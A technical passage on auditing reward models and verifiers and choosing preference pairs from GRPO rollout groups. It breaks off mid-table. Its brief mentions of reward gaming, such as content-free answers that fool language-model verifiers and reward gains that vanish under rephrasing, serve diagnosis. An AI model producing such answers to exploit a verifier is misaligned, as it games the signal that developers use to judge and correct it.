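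An easier check is to score the same groups with a second reward model and count how many pairs the two models order differently. Frequent disagreement means that at least one of them is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models and people rank a long list of everyday items, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread". It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models (about 78% of pairs in the same order), but only 0.29 between a reward model and people (about 65%).

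Agreement with people fell further among items with similar ratings, to 0.19 for the 100 highest-rated items and 0.08 for the 100 lowest-rated. These figures correspond to agreement on about 60% and 54% of pairs. Short item names are a poor substitute for full answers, and the human raters could also see pictures, but one would expect such a drop for close comparisons of any kind.

Ranking accuracy also counts every error as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the language models improved. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Part of their explanation is that reinforcement learning rarely makes an answer more likely if it scores below the policy's average reward, so the order of two such answers hardly matters.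 That argument doesn't fully apply to preference pairs, because when both answers in a pair are poor, the loss still pushes the model toward the one ranked higher.

### Verifier errors

A verifier doesn't have to rank answers finely, but its mistakes affect pairs more than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers to a prompt are correct, and that the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 correct and 45 wrong ones, and rejects 10 correct and 855 wrong ones. It classifies 94.5% of the answers correctly, but a third of the answers it accepts are wrong.

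Each preference pair joins an accepted answer to a rejected one. If the errors are independent, the pairs divide as follows:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 65.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 32.9% |
| Correct | Correct | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.4% |

About a third of the pairs join two answers of equal correctness, while under 1% are reversed. What the equal pairs teach depends on why the verifier made its mistakes. If the mistakes are random, either answer in an equal pair is as likely to be the preferred one, so the pushes cancel on average. For a truly correct and a truly wrong answer, the verifier produces the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% and the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The difference is 85%, or

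$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses J as the factor by which random errors shrink the learning signal. The signal keeps its direction as long as J is positive. But if the 45 wrong answers were accepted because they share a feature, such as a particular notation, the equal pairs consistently favour that feature.

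The survey reports very different error rates for different kinds of verifier. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the same calculation gives the share of pairs with two equally correct answers at three levels of difficulty:

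| Verifier | 10% of answers correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 34% | 14% | 49% |
| Rule-based checker | 1% | 9% | 48% |
| Language model | 77% | 37% | 67% |

Reversed pairs stay below 6% throughout the table. Wrongly accepted answers do the most damage on hard prompts, where correct answers are rare, and wrongly rejected answers do the most damage on easy prompts. Developers using a rule-based checker therefore have the most reason to worry about prompts that the policy nearly always gets right, while those using a language-model verifier have reason to worry about all prompts.

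Other measurements also show that rule-based checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on the most difficult dataset. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of correct answers.

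The relevant error rate for the rejected half of a pair is the share of rejected answers that are actually correct, which can be higher still. *TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. The false-negative ratio varied by problem source and exceeded 50% for one source, so a developer should calculate error rates separately for each.

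Unit tests for programs more often err by accepting wrong programs. The survey reports that the original tests of MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct samples.

The worked example also assumes that errors on different answers are independent, but in practice they cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. In the extreme case, the reference answer is wrong, so the verifier rejects every correct answer to that prompt, and any pair that includes a correct answer is reversed.

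Random errors are often tolerable. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors within a group seem to do more harm. On programming tasks, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, but flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. All these figures come from the survey and concern ordinary reinforcement learning, not pair losses.

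Part of a verifier's error can be measured without labels. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, and checked whether verifiers still accepted them, so any rejection was a mistake. Four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on half of them. For that library's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, which are easy to fix.

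The same method finds wrongly accepted answers if the rewrite changes the meaning. Xin added 1 to numerical answers or subtracted 1 from them. One verifier rejected all the altered answers below 10,000 and accepted all those of 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. An average error rate would have hidden this pattern. The test needs no human labelling or specialised hardware, so a developer can run it before sampling any groups. It does not cover mistakes in finding the final answer within a long response, or errors in the reference answers.

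### Reward gaps and scoring noise

A reward model's score contains some error, and the error matters most when two answers are close. Suppose the true scores of two answers differ by $d$, and each observed score adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_{\text{noise}}$. The noise in the difference then has standard deviation $s_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2}$, so the chance that the observed order is the reverse of the true one is

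$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5, it takes these values:

| True gap | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 0.2% |

If the scores in example B were true, noise of 0.5 would reverse about 2.8 of the 28 pairs on average. Five pairs have a gap of 0.3 or less, and they would account for about 70% of the reversals. Dropping the closest pairs removes most of these errors. The next section covers how to choose the gap threshold. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, give a stricter condition for noise that never exceeds a limit η. The whole order is certain to stay the same only if the smallest nonzero gap is larger than 2η. Example B has two gaps of 0.1, so the guarantee would require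 noise below 0.05.

A developer can measure the noise of a judge that samples its verdicts by scoring the same answers several times. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) did this for 500 prompts with eight answers each, repeating the scoring four times. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16. Noise of that size reverses a gap of 0.1 about a third of the time, but a gap of 0.5 only 1% to 2% of the time. Ranking a prompt's answers together lowered the variance to 0.016. But variance also falls when rewards occupy a narrower range, so it is more useful to compare the noise with the typical gap between rewards.

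Averaging repeated scores reduces this kind of noise. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, scored each AI-written data report three times and used the mean. Averaging three independent scores reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.29, which lowers the chance of reversing a gap of 0.5 from 24% to 11%. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

Repeated scoring can't reveal the errors of a reward model that always returns the same score for the same text. A developer can instead change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the ranking. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering 24 reward-model configurations, ranks the same four answers under paraphrased prompts and checks whether the order stays the same. A model can keep choosing the right best answer but reorder the rest, which would matter to a developer who builds pairs from the whole group.

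The reversal formula starts from the true gap, which nobody observes. Suppose the true scores in a group are normally distributed with standard deviation $v$. The observed scores then have standard deviation $o = \sqrt{v^2 + s_{\text{noise}}^2}$, and for an observed gap $D$,

$$P(\text{correct order} \mid D) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\,v}{\sqrt{2}\,s_{\text{noise}}\,o}\right).$$

Averaged over all pairs, the accuracy is

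$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{v}{s_{\text{noise}}}\right).$$

The second formula estimates the noise from a measured accuracy, and the first then predicts how accuracy depends on the gap. The best average on-policy accuracy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* is 66%, which implies noise about 1.8 times as large as the true differences in quality. The table gives the predictions for three average accuracies, with gaps measured in standard deviations of the observed scores.

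| Observed gap | 59% average accuracy | 66% average accuracy | 76% average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 58% | 65% |
| 1 | 58% | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 66% | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% | 99% |

In example B, the first and last answers are 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the reward model were right on only 66% of pairs overall, the chance that the first answer is truly better than the last would be about 90%, not the 99% or more that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. The chance that the first is better than the second would be 52%. These predictions come from a simple model, and real errors may be larger for unusual answers, so a developer should check the predictions against labels.

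### How normalisation magnifies small differences

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight answers scoring 0.700, 0.701 and so on up to 0.707 get the same advantages as eight scoring 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The top answer's advantage is 1.53 in both cases.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an image generator trained on groups of eight images per prompt. Reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO magnified the small differences because its gradient is divided by the group's standard deviation. They call this an "illusory advantage" when the differences are meaningless. Training with one reward model led to oversaturated images and training with another to unnaturally dark ones, while the reward kept rising. On the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training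 with the first reward model, and 63.6 after training with the second.

Comparing the images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward raised the score to 69.5. This doesn't prove that normalisation caused the failures, because the comparisons came from a different judge, one that reasons before it decides. Normalisation still amplifies small reward differences, though, and a pair loss likewise turns a difference of 0.001 into a full preference unless the developer filters it out.

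Low-spread groups are common enough to matter. Cui and colleagues examined a run in which a small model was trained to imitate GPT-5's answers, with rewards from a critic trained to tell the two models' answers apart. In about 8.5% of groups, the standard deviation of the rewards was less than 15% of the standard deviation across all rewards at that step. It was less than 25% in about 15% of groups, and these shares barely changed during the run. The critic was not trained to separate the small model's answers from one another, so other reward models may produce fewer such groups. A developer can calculate the same shares from logged rewards.

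The size of a gap is informative only relative to the error in the scores, so a small gap isn't always noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested a reward that ranked answers perfectly but had artificially close scores. A policy trained on it without division by the standard deviation improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate rewards with larger gaps. Magnifying the differences between such scores, or using only their order, should help.

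### Length, format and style

A reward model can rank answers the same way every time and still favor the wrong quality, such as length or the use of headings and bullet points. To check for a length bias, the developer can count how often the reward model scores the longer answer higher and compare that with how often people choose the longer answer in the same pairs. The human choices are needed because longer answers may really be better. If the reward model scores the longer answer higher in 70% of pairs and people choose it in 55%, the excess suggests a length bias. The developer can confirm it by checking whether people agree with the reward model less often when it favors the longer answer than when it favors the shorter one.

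Another test is to change an answer's style while keeping its content. The developer rewrites a sample of answers to be shorter, plainer or differently formatted, scores them again and compares the change with the typical reward gap in a group. If removing the headings moves the score by 0.4 and most gaps are below 0.5, formatting could decide many of the pairs. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its reward gain disappeared.

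Language models used as verifiers also need a simpler test, using answers with no useful content, such as a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. According to the survey, such answers raised the average rate of accepting wrong answers to 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Training can make these answers common even if the policy rarely produces them at first. A later section covers how to recognise reward gaming.

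### Several qualities in one number

Many rewards add up scores for different things. Yari and Koto gave 2.0 points for a correct answer, up to 0.9 for the required format and up to 1.0 for calibration, which is how well the model's stated confidence matched the result. The calibration score is 1 − (a − q)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets the highest calibration score when the stated confidence is zero.

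| Answer | Correctness | Format | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bad format, 0% confidence | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, good format, 0% confidence | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, good format, 90% confidence | 0 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Wrong, bad format, 100% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible reward for a correct answer is 2.0, and the highest possible reward for a wrong one is 1.9. Every correct answer therefore outranks every wrong one by at least 0.1 if the verifier is right. Slightly different weights could break this ordering. For example, if format earned 1.1 points, the second answer in the table would outrank the first.

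A pair of two wrong answers trains the policy only on format and stated confidence, because the reward doesn't measure which answer came closer to a solution. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two wrong answers. These pairs can help a developer who wants a model that formats its answers properly and admits doubt, but they don't supervise its mathematical reasoning.

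The size of the gap is also misleading here. Yari and Koto keep only pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold, to "retain only reliable comparisons". With their weights, two wrong answers can be up to 1.9 apart, while a correct and a wrong answer can be as little as 0.1 apart. A threshold of 0.2 could therefore drop a pair that would train correctness and keep one that would train formatting. One can check for this by logging each part of the reward separately and recording which part produced most of each pair's gap.

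Partial credit can cause problems even when it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the half-points could lead the model to learn only that one. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

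Some judgments may not fit on a single scale. If people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. A developer can look for such cycles by having people compare all three pairs among three answers. Random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, so a rate near 25% would mean the labels contain almost no order.

People also disagree with one another. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, both by comparing pairs and by giving each painting a score from 1 to 5. The order implied by one expert's judgments matched the group's order on 79% of pairs when the experts compared paintings and on 69% when they scored them. The group's order included that expert's own judgments, so agreement between independent people would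 be lower. Text may be easier or harder to judge than paintings, but we can't expect a reward model to match one person's choices much more often than other people do.

### Changes in the policy during training

These measurements all describe how a reward performs on answers from one version of the policy. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi report a larger change for a verifier that works without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

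These comparisons involve different models, not successive versions of one policy. A closer example in the survey is a training run on medical questions, where a weak judge awarded points for meeting listed criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not really met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Accuracy can also fall while the reward model's errors stay the same, because the policy's answers to a prompt may become more alike as it improves. If the true standard deviation of quality within a group shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 while the noise stays at 0.5, the formula for average accuracy gives a drop from 85% to 75%.

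Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. A developer who trains on pairs should also repeat the check at a few points in between, using newly sampled answers each time. Rescoring the original sample would show only that the reward model had not changed.

### An audit of within-group pairs

The most direct test is to label a sample of pairs from the policy's own groups and plot how often the labels agree with the reward at each size of gap. It covers the order, the noise and much of the style problem together. A workable version has six steps:

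1. Sample groups for several hundred prompts from the training set, with the same settings as in training.
2. Divide the possible pairs into four or five ranges of reward gap, and draw about 100 pairs from each, with no more than one pair per prompt.
3. Show the two answers in random order, without their rewards, and ask which is better on the quality that training should improve. Allow ties.
4. Have a second person label at least a quarter of the pairs, to find out how often people agree.
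5. Plot the agreement between labels and reward for each range, with the share of ties and the agreement between people alongside.
6. Repeat the plot separately for pairs in which the reward prefers the longer answer and those in which it prefers the shorter one.

The developer draws equally from each range because large gaps may be rare in a random sample. To estimate accuracy over all pairs, the developer weights each range by its share of the training pairs. Using only one pair per prompt keeps the labels independent, since pairs from one group often share an answer. With 100 pairs in a range and 75% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish 75% agreement from the 50% expected by chance, but not from 80%.

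The audit by Gan and colleagues followed a similar plan on a smaller scale. For each of two datasets, they sorted about 1,500 reports by an automated judge's score and took five at even steps from lowest to highest. Four people with data analysis experience then compared the five reports in pairs. They repeated this for three versions of the judge. The average Kendall's τ between judge and people ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, which means they ordered about 70% to 83% of pairs the same way. Five reports give only ten pairs, so a single disagreement changes τ by 0.2. Spreading the reports across the full score range also makes them easier to compare than those in a typical group.

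Zhao and colleagues' results support asking for comparisons instead of separate ratings. Comparisons also match how the pair loss uses the data.

For a reward model, the curve should start near 50% and rise with the gap, towards the rate at which people agree with one another. If it stays near 50%, the reward can't order this policy's answers, and no choice of pairs will fix that. If agreement is high even for small gaps, almost every pair is usable. If agreement falls at the largest gaps, this suggests that extreme scores are often mistakes, as the −3.0 in example B might be. The developer should then read those answers before training, because most selection rules keep the pairs with the largest gaps.

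A binary verifier gives every pair the same reward gap, so the developer plots the audit results against the fraction of the group that the verifier accepted instead. The labeller marks each answer as correct or wrong, and the plot shows the shares of properly ordered, equal and reversed pairs. A high share of equal pairs suggests that the verifier accepted wrong answers if it occurs in groups with few accepted answers, and that it rejected correct ones if it occurs in groups with few rejections.

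## Choosing which pairs to build from a group

A group of eight rollouts yields up to 28 preference pairs, and the developer chooses which to train on. If a reward model scores the rollouts, this choice determines how strongly a few extreme scores affect the update, while if a verifier scores them, it mainly determines how much weight each prompt gets.

### All pairs, one pair, or pairs above a threshold

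The simplest rule keeps every pair with unequal rewards. Many DPO pipelines pair only the best answer with the worst. Others keep every pair whose reward gap reaches a threshold, as Yari and Koto do in AMIR-GRPO. The table applies these three rules to example B, as well as a fourth that pairs the best answer with each of the others. For each answer, it lists wins minus losses among the chosen pairs. This difference determines how strongly the first training step from the reference policy pushes the answer's probability up or down.

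| Rollout | Score | All 28 pairs | Gap of at least 0.5 (23 pairs) | Best against the rest (7 pairs) | Best against worst (1 pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | −3.0 | −7 | −7 | −1 | −1 |

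A threshold of 0.5 removes five pairs: the three among the top three answers, rollouts 4 and 5, and rollouts 6 and 7. The top three answers now have the same coefficient, which suits their scores of 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8 better than coefficients of 7, 5 and 3.

Raising the threshold to 2.0 leaves 11 pairs, and rollout 8 is the rejected answer in seven of them. At 2.5, only those seven remain, so the policy mostly learns from this group to avoid one answer. All seven pairs depend on rollout 8's score of −3.0, so a mistake in that score would affect them all.

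A sensible threshold is the smallest gap at which people in the audit described in the previous section agree with the reward often enough, say 70% of the time. The threshold is usually better set in the reward model's own units than in group standard deviations, because a threshold in standard deviations still keeps some pairs when all the scores in a group differ only by noise. With a binary verifier, every pair has a gap of 1, so a threshold keeps either all the pairs or none.

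*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues for pairing the best answer with each of the others. Among K candidates, only 2/K of all pairs include the best one (25% for K = 8), and comparisons between middling answers add variance. But this rule penalizes rollout 2, which scored 1.9, as heavily as rollout 8. It also makes every pair depend on the reward model having correctly identified the best answer.

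A developer can also use the policy's probabilities to choose a pair. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) picks the pair with the largest product of reward gap and DPO weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, using an estimate of the margin $m$. Suppose $\beta m$ is 3 for rollouts 1 and 8, and 0 for rollouts 1 and 7. The products are 0.05 × 5.1 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15, so the rule picks rollouts 1 and 7. When all margins are zero, it picks the best and worst answers.

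### Evidence on using more than one pair

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, compared one pair per prompt with many. They scored answers from 16 models with a reward model, marked the top half of each group as preferred and the bottom half as rejected, and ignored the order within each half. Pairing each preferred answer with each rejected one gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs for a group of 16. The table shows scores averaged over their mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks.

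| Model | One random pair | Best against worst | All preferred–rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that using several answers consistently beats training on single pairs, but their smallest model is an exception. For the two larger models, pairing the best answer with the worst closes more than half of the gap between using a random pair and using all pairs. The comparison is fairest for the largest model, where they used groups of eight and the same $\beta$ throughout. For the other two models, they tried four values of $\beta$ for most methods but only one for the best-worst pair.

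They also ran a test closer to GRPO, sampling eight answers per mathematics problem from the policy itself and scoring them with a verifier. Training on all pairs averaged 46.6% over six benchmarks, and training on a random pair averaged 45.7%. They reported each method's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, so the 0.9-point difference is weak evidence.

In theory, averaging the gradient over all preferred–rejected pairs in a group should help somewhat. For a given group, this average equals the expected gradient from one random pair, but it removes the variation that comes from the choice of pair. With the 7-billion-parameter model, results improved up to groups of eight answers and changed little at sixteen.

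Using all pairs need not require much more computation per answer. Passing each of the 64 pairs through the model separately would mean processing 128 answers instead of 16. Leng and colleagues first compute every answer's log-probability, then calculate one coefficient per answer from all the pairs that include it, and then compute each answer's gradient once. This gives the same gradient as the full sum over pairs.

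More elaborate selection has less support. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method had no significant advantage, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random pairs. Such methods are meant to reduce labeling, which matters less when the whole group already has rewards.

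### Pair counts with a binary verifier

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Two rollouts receive different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p), and a group has G(G − 1)/2 combinations of two rollouts, so the expected number of preference pairs is

$$G(G-1)\,p(1-p).$$

The group is uniform, and gives no pairs, if every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong. The chance that it is not uniform is

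$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts and a 10% success rate, a group gives about 5 pairs on average, but the number varies widely. About 43% of groups are uniform and give no pairs, 38% have one correct answer and give 7 pairs, and 15% have two correct answers and give 12.

*Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action. It samples five responses per input, removes duplicates and pairs right verdicts with wrong ones. This produced 559 pairs from 880 inputs, with at most two rejected responses per input, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs. A later section covers ways to get a training signal from uniform groups.

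### How pair counts weight prompts

Pooling all the pairs in a batch gives more weight to prompts of middling difficulty, as Dr. GRPO does. Averaging within each prompt gives equal weight to all groups that have pairs and none to the rest, so a prompt's expected weight depends on how often its sampled answers get different rewards. The table shows the expected weights under both methods for groups of eight, relative to a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time.

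| Success rate | Expected pairs | Chance of a non-uniform group | Weight with pooled pairs | Weight when averaged per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 57% | 36% | 57% |
| 25% | 10.5 | 90% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 14.0 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

An easy prompt with a success rate of 90% has the same figures as a hard one with a success rate of 10%. Larger groups make the weights more even only if the developer averages per prompt. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of groups of sixteen contain both right and wrong answers, as do nearly all groups of 64. If the developer pools the pairs instead, the relative weight stays at 36% for any group size.

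Averaging per prompt gives hard prompts more influence. The policy may have most to learn from these prompts, but verifier errors on them also become more harmful. If a group has only one accepted answer, all seven of its pairs depend on that verdict, yet the group counts as much as one with four accepted answers. Averaging per prompt is therefore fairly safe with a strict rule-based checker but risky with a language model that accepts many wrong answers. Capping the number of pairs per prompt, as *Q-Reflector* does with rejected responses, is a compromise between the two weightings.

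Scores from a reward model rarely tie, so without a threshold each group of eight gives 28 pairs and both averages weight prompts equally. With a threshold, groups with widely spread scores keep more pairs, so pooling gives those prompts more weight.

### Why 28 pairs are not 28 independent observations

Each rollout in a group of eight appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one scoring mistake can affect a quarter of them. If rollout 8 in example B is really the best answer, the reward model's one error reverses seven pairs. In example A, which has two accepted answers, wrongly accepting one of them spoils 6 of the 12 pairs.

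Hoeffding's theory of averages over pairs, which Zhou and colleagues apply to GRPO, puts limits on how much 28 pairs are worth. Let $\zeta_2$ be the variance of some quantity measured on one pair, and $\zeta_1$ the covariance between two pairs that share a rollout. The variance of the average over all pairs is

$$\frac{4(G-2)\,\zeta_1 + 2\,\zeta_2}{G(G-1)}.$$

If pairs that share a rollout are uncorrelated, $\zeta_1$ is zero and the variance for G = 8 is $\zeta_2/28$, the same as for 28 independent pairs. At the largest possible $\zeta_1$, which is $\zeta_2/2$, the variance is $\zeta_2/4$. The 28 pairs are therefore equivalent to between 4 and 28 independent pairs. The lower bound of 4 is also the number of pairs that eight rollouts can form without reusing a rollout.

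In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the choice of answers to pair mattered more than the number of pairs. They trained a summarisation model on pairs in which each sampled summary appeared only once, and a larger language model compared the trained model's summaries with the reference summaries. With 8 samples and 4 pairs per document, the trained model won 68.5% of comparisons. With 64 samples and 32 pairs, it won 68.8%. When they chose 8 of the 64 summaries by rejection sampling and formed only 4 pairs, it won 71.9%.

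Building more pairs from one prompt also doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between prompts, which *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats as a separate source of error in GRPO's gradient. Only sampling more prompts reduces that error. A developer should therefore split training and validation data by prompt, and calculate margins of error from the number of prompts rather than the number of pairs.

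Rollouts can also be near-copies of one another even though the policy samples them independently. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from the Gap*, found that among rollouts with the same advantage, those that shared more short word sequences tended to have more similar gradients. They removed near-duplicates from GRPO groups and sampled fewer rollouts when many were redundant. Training on two sets of geometry problems became about twice as fast on average, and accuracy on other visual reasoning benchmarks rose by about 1.6%. They did not test a pair loss, but it has the same problem. If a group contains three nearly identical correct answers, each wrong answer is paired with all three, and the loss counts almost the same comparison three times.

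### Best against worst as the number of samples grows

The most detailed study of pair selection with a reward model is *Finding the Sweet Spot*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025). They used DPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the base versions of both after basic fine-tuning on conversations. A reward model scored up to 200 sampled answers per prompt. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an automatic judge compares each answer with a reference model's. Their main measure was the win rate, corrected for answer length.

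They first used the standard rule, which pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. More samples did not bring steady improvement. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss reached lower values with more samples, which they interpret as overfitting.

For each prompt, they then took seven of the 200 answers: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those with rewards closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each dataset, for 84 runs.

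Pairs generally worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean and the chosen answer was either the highest-scoring one or one two standard deviations above the mean. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, training on pairs two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the standard rule with five samples. Pairs with small gaps did badly. Pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.63%, still above the 23.75% the model scored before training.

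A check with 400 samples per prompt on the same model gave a similar pattern:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 below | 48.3% |
| Highest | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | 1 above | 42.3% |
| Highest | 2 above | 28.4% |
| 2 above | Lowest | 39.4% |
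| 2 above | 2 below | 50.7% |

When the highest-scoring answer was the preferred one, any rejected answer from the mean down to two standard deviations below it gave nearly the same result. With 805 questions, differences of a point or so could be chance. The large losses came from rejecting the lowest-scoring answer or one that scored too close to the preferred answer. These results support a looser rule than always rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean, the position Xiao and colleagues call crucial.

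Their practical rule is to sample n answers, then use the best of all n as the preferred answer and the worst of five picked at random from the n as the rejected one. Results improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. But if rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it is more than two below only 11% of the time. The rule probably works because it avoids the very lowest rewards, rather than because it picks out a particular point in the distribution.

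The same calculation suggests that pairing the best answer with the worst is less risky at ordinary GRPO group sizes. The lowest of eight normally distributed rewards is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.8 for the lowest of sixteen and 2.7 for the lowest of 200. Individual groups can still contain an outlier. In example B, the outlier is rollout 8, which is also the answer closest to two standard deviations below the mean, so choosing the answer nearest that point would still select it. Rejecting the worst of five randomly drawn answers would avoid it in three out of eight random draws.

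Sampling many more answers also helps only modestly. Xiao and colleagues quote a 48.2% win rate that earlier researchers obtained with DPO on the same Llama model, using five samples per prompt. Among their own runs that used the highest-scoring answer from 400 samples, the best reached 49.1%.

### Why the top score is too good to be true

The highest score in a group usually overstates the answer's quality, because the answer came first partly because it was good and partly because its scoring error was positive. Sampling more answers creates more chances for a large positive error. Similarly, the lowest score usually understates the answer's quality, because the answer came last partly due to a negative error.

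If true quality and scoring noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations $v$ and $s_{\text{noise}}$, an answer's expected true quality above the mean is its score above the mean multiplied by

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2 + s_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

This fraction is 50% for a reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly, and about 23% for one that orders 66% correctly. The table gives the averages for the top answer, in standard deviations of the observed scores.

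| Rollouts | Top score above the mean | True quality, 75% accuracy | True quality, 66% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
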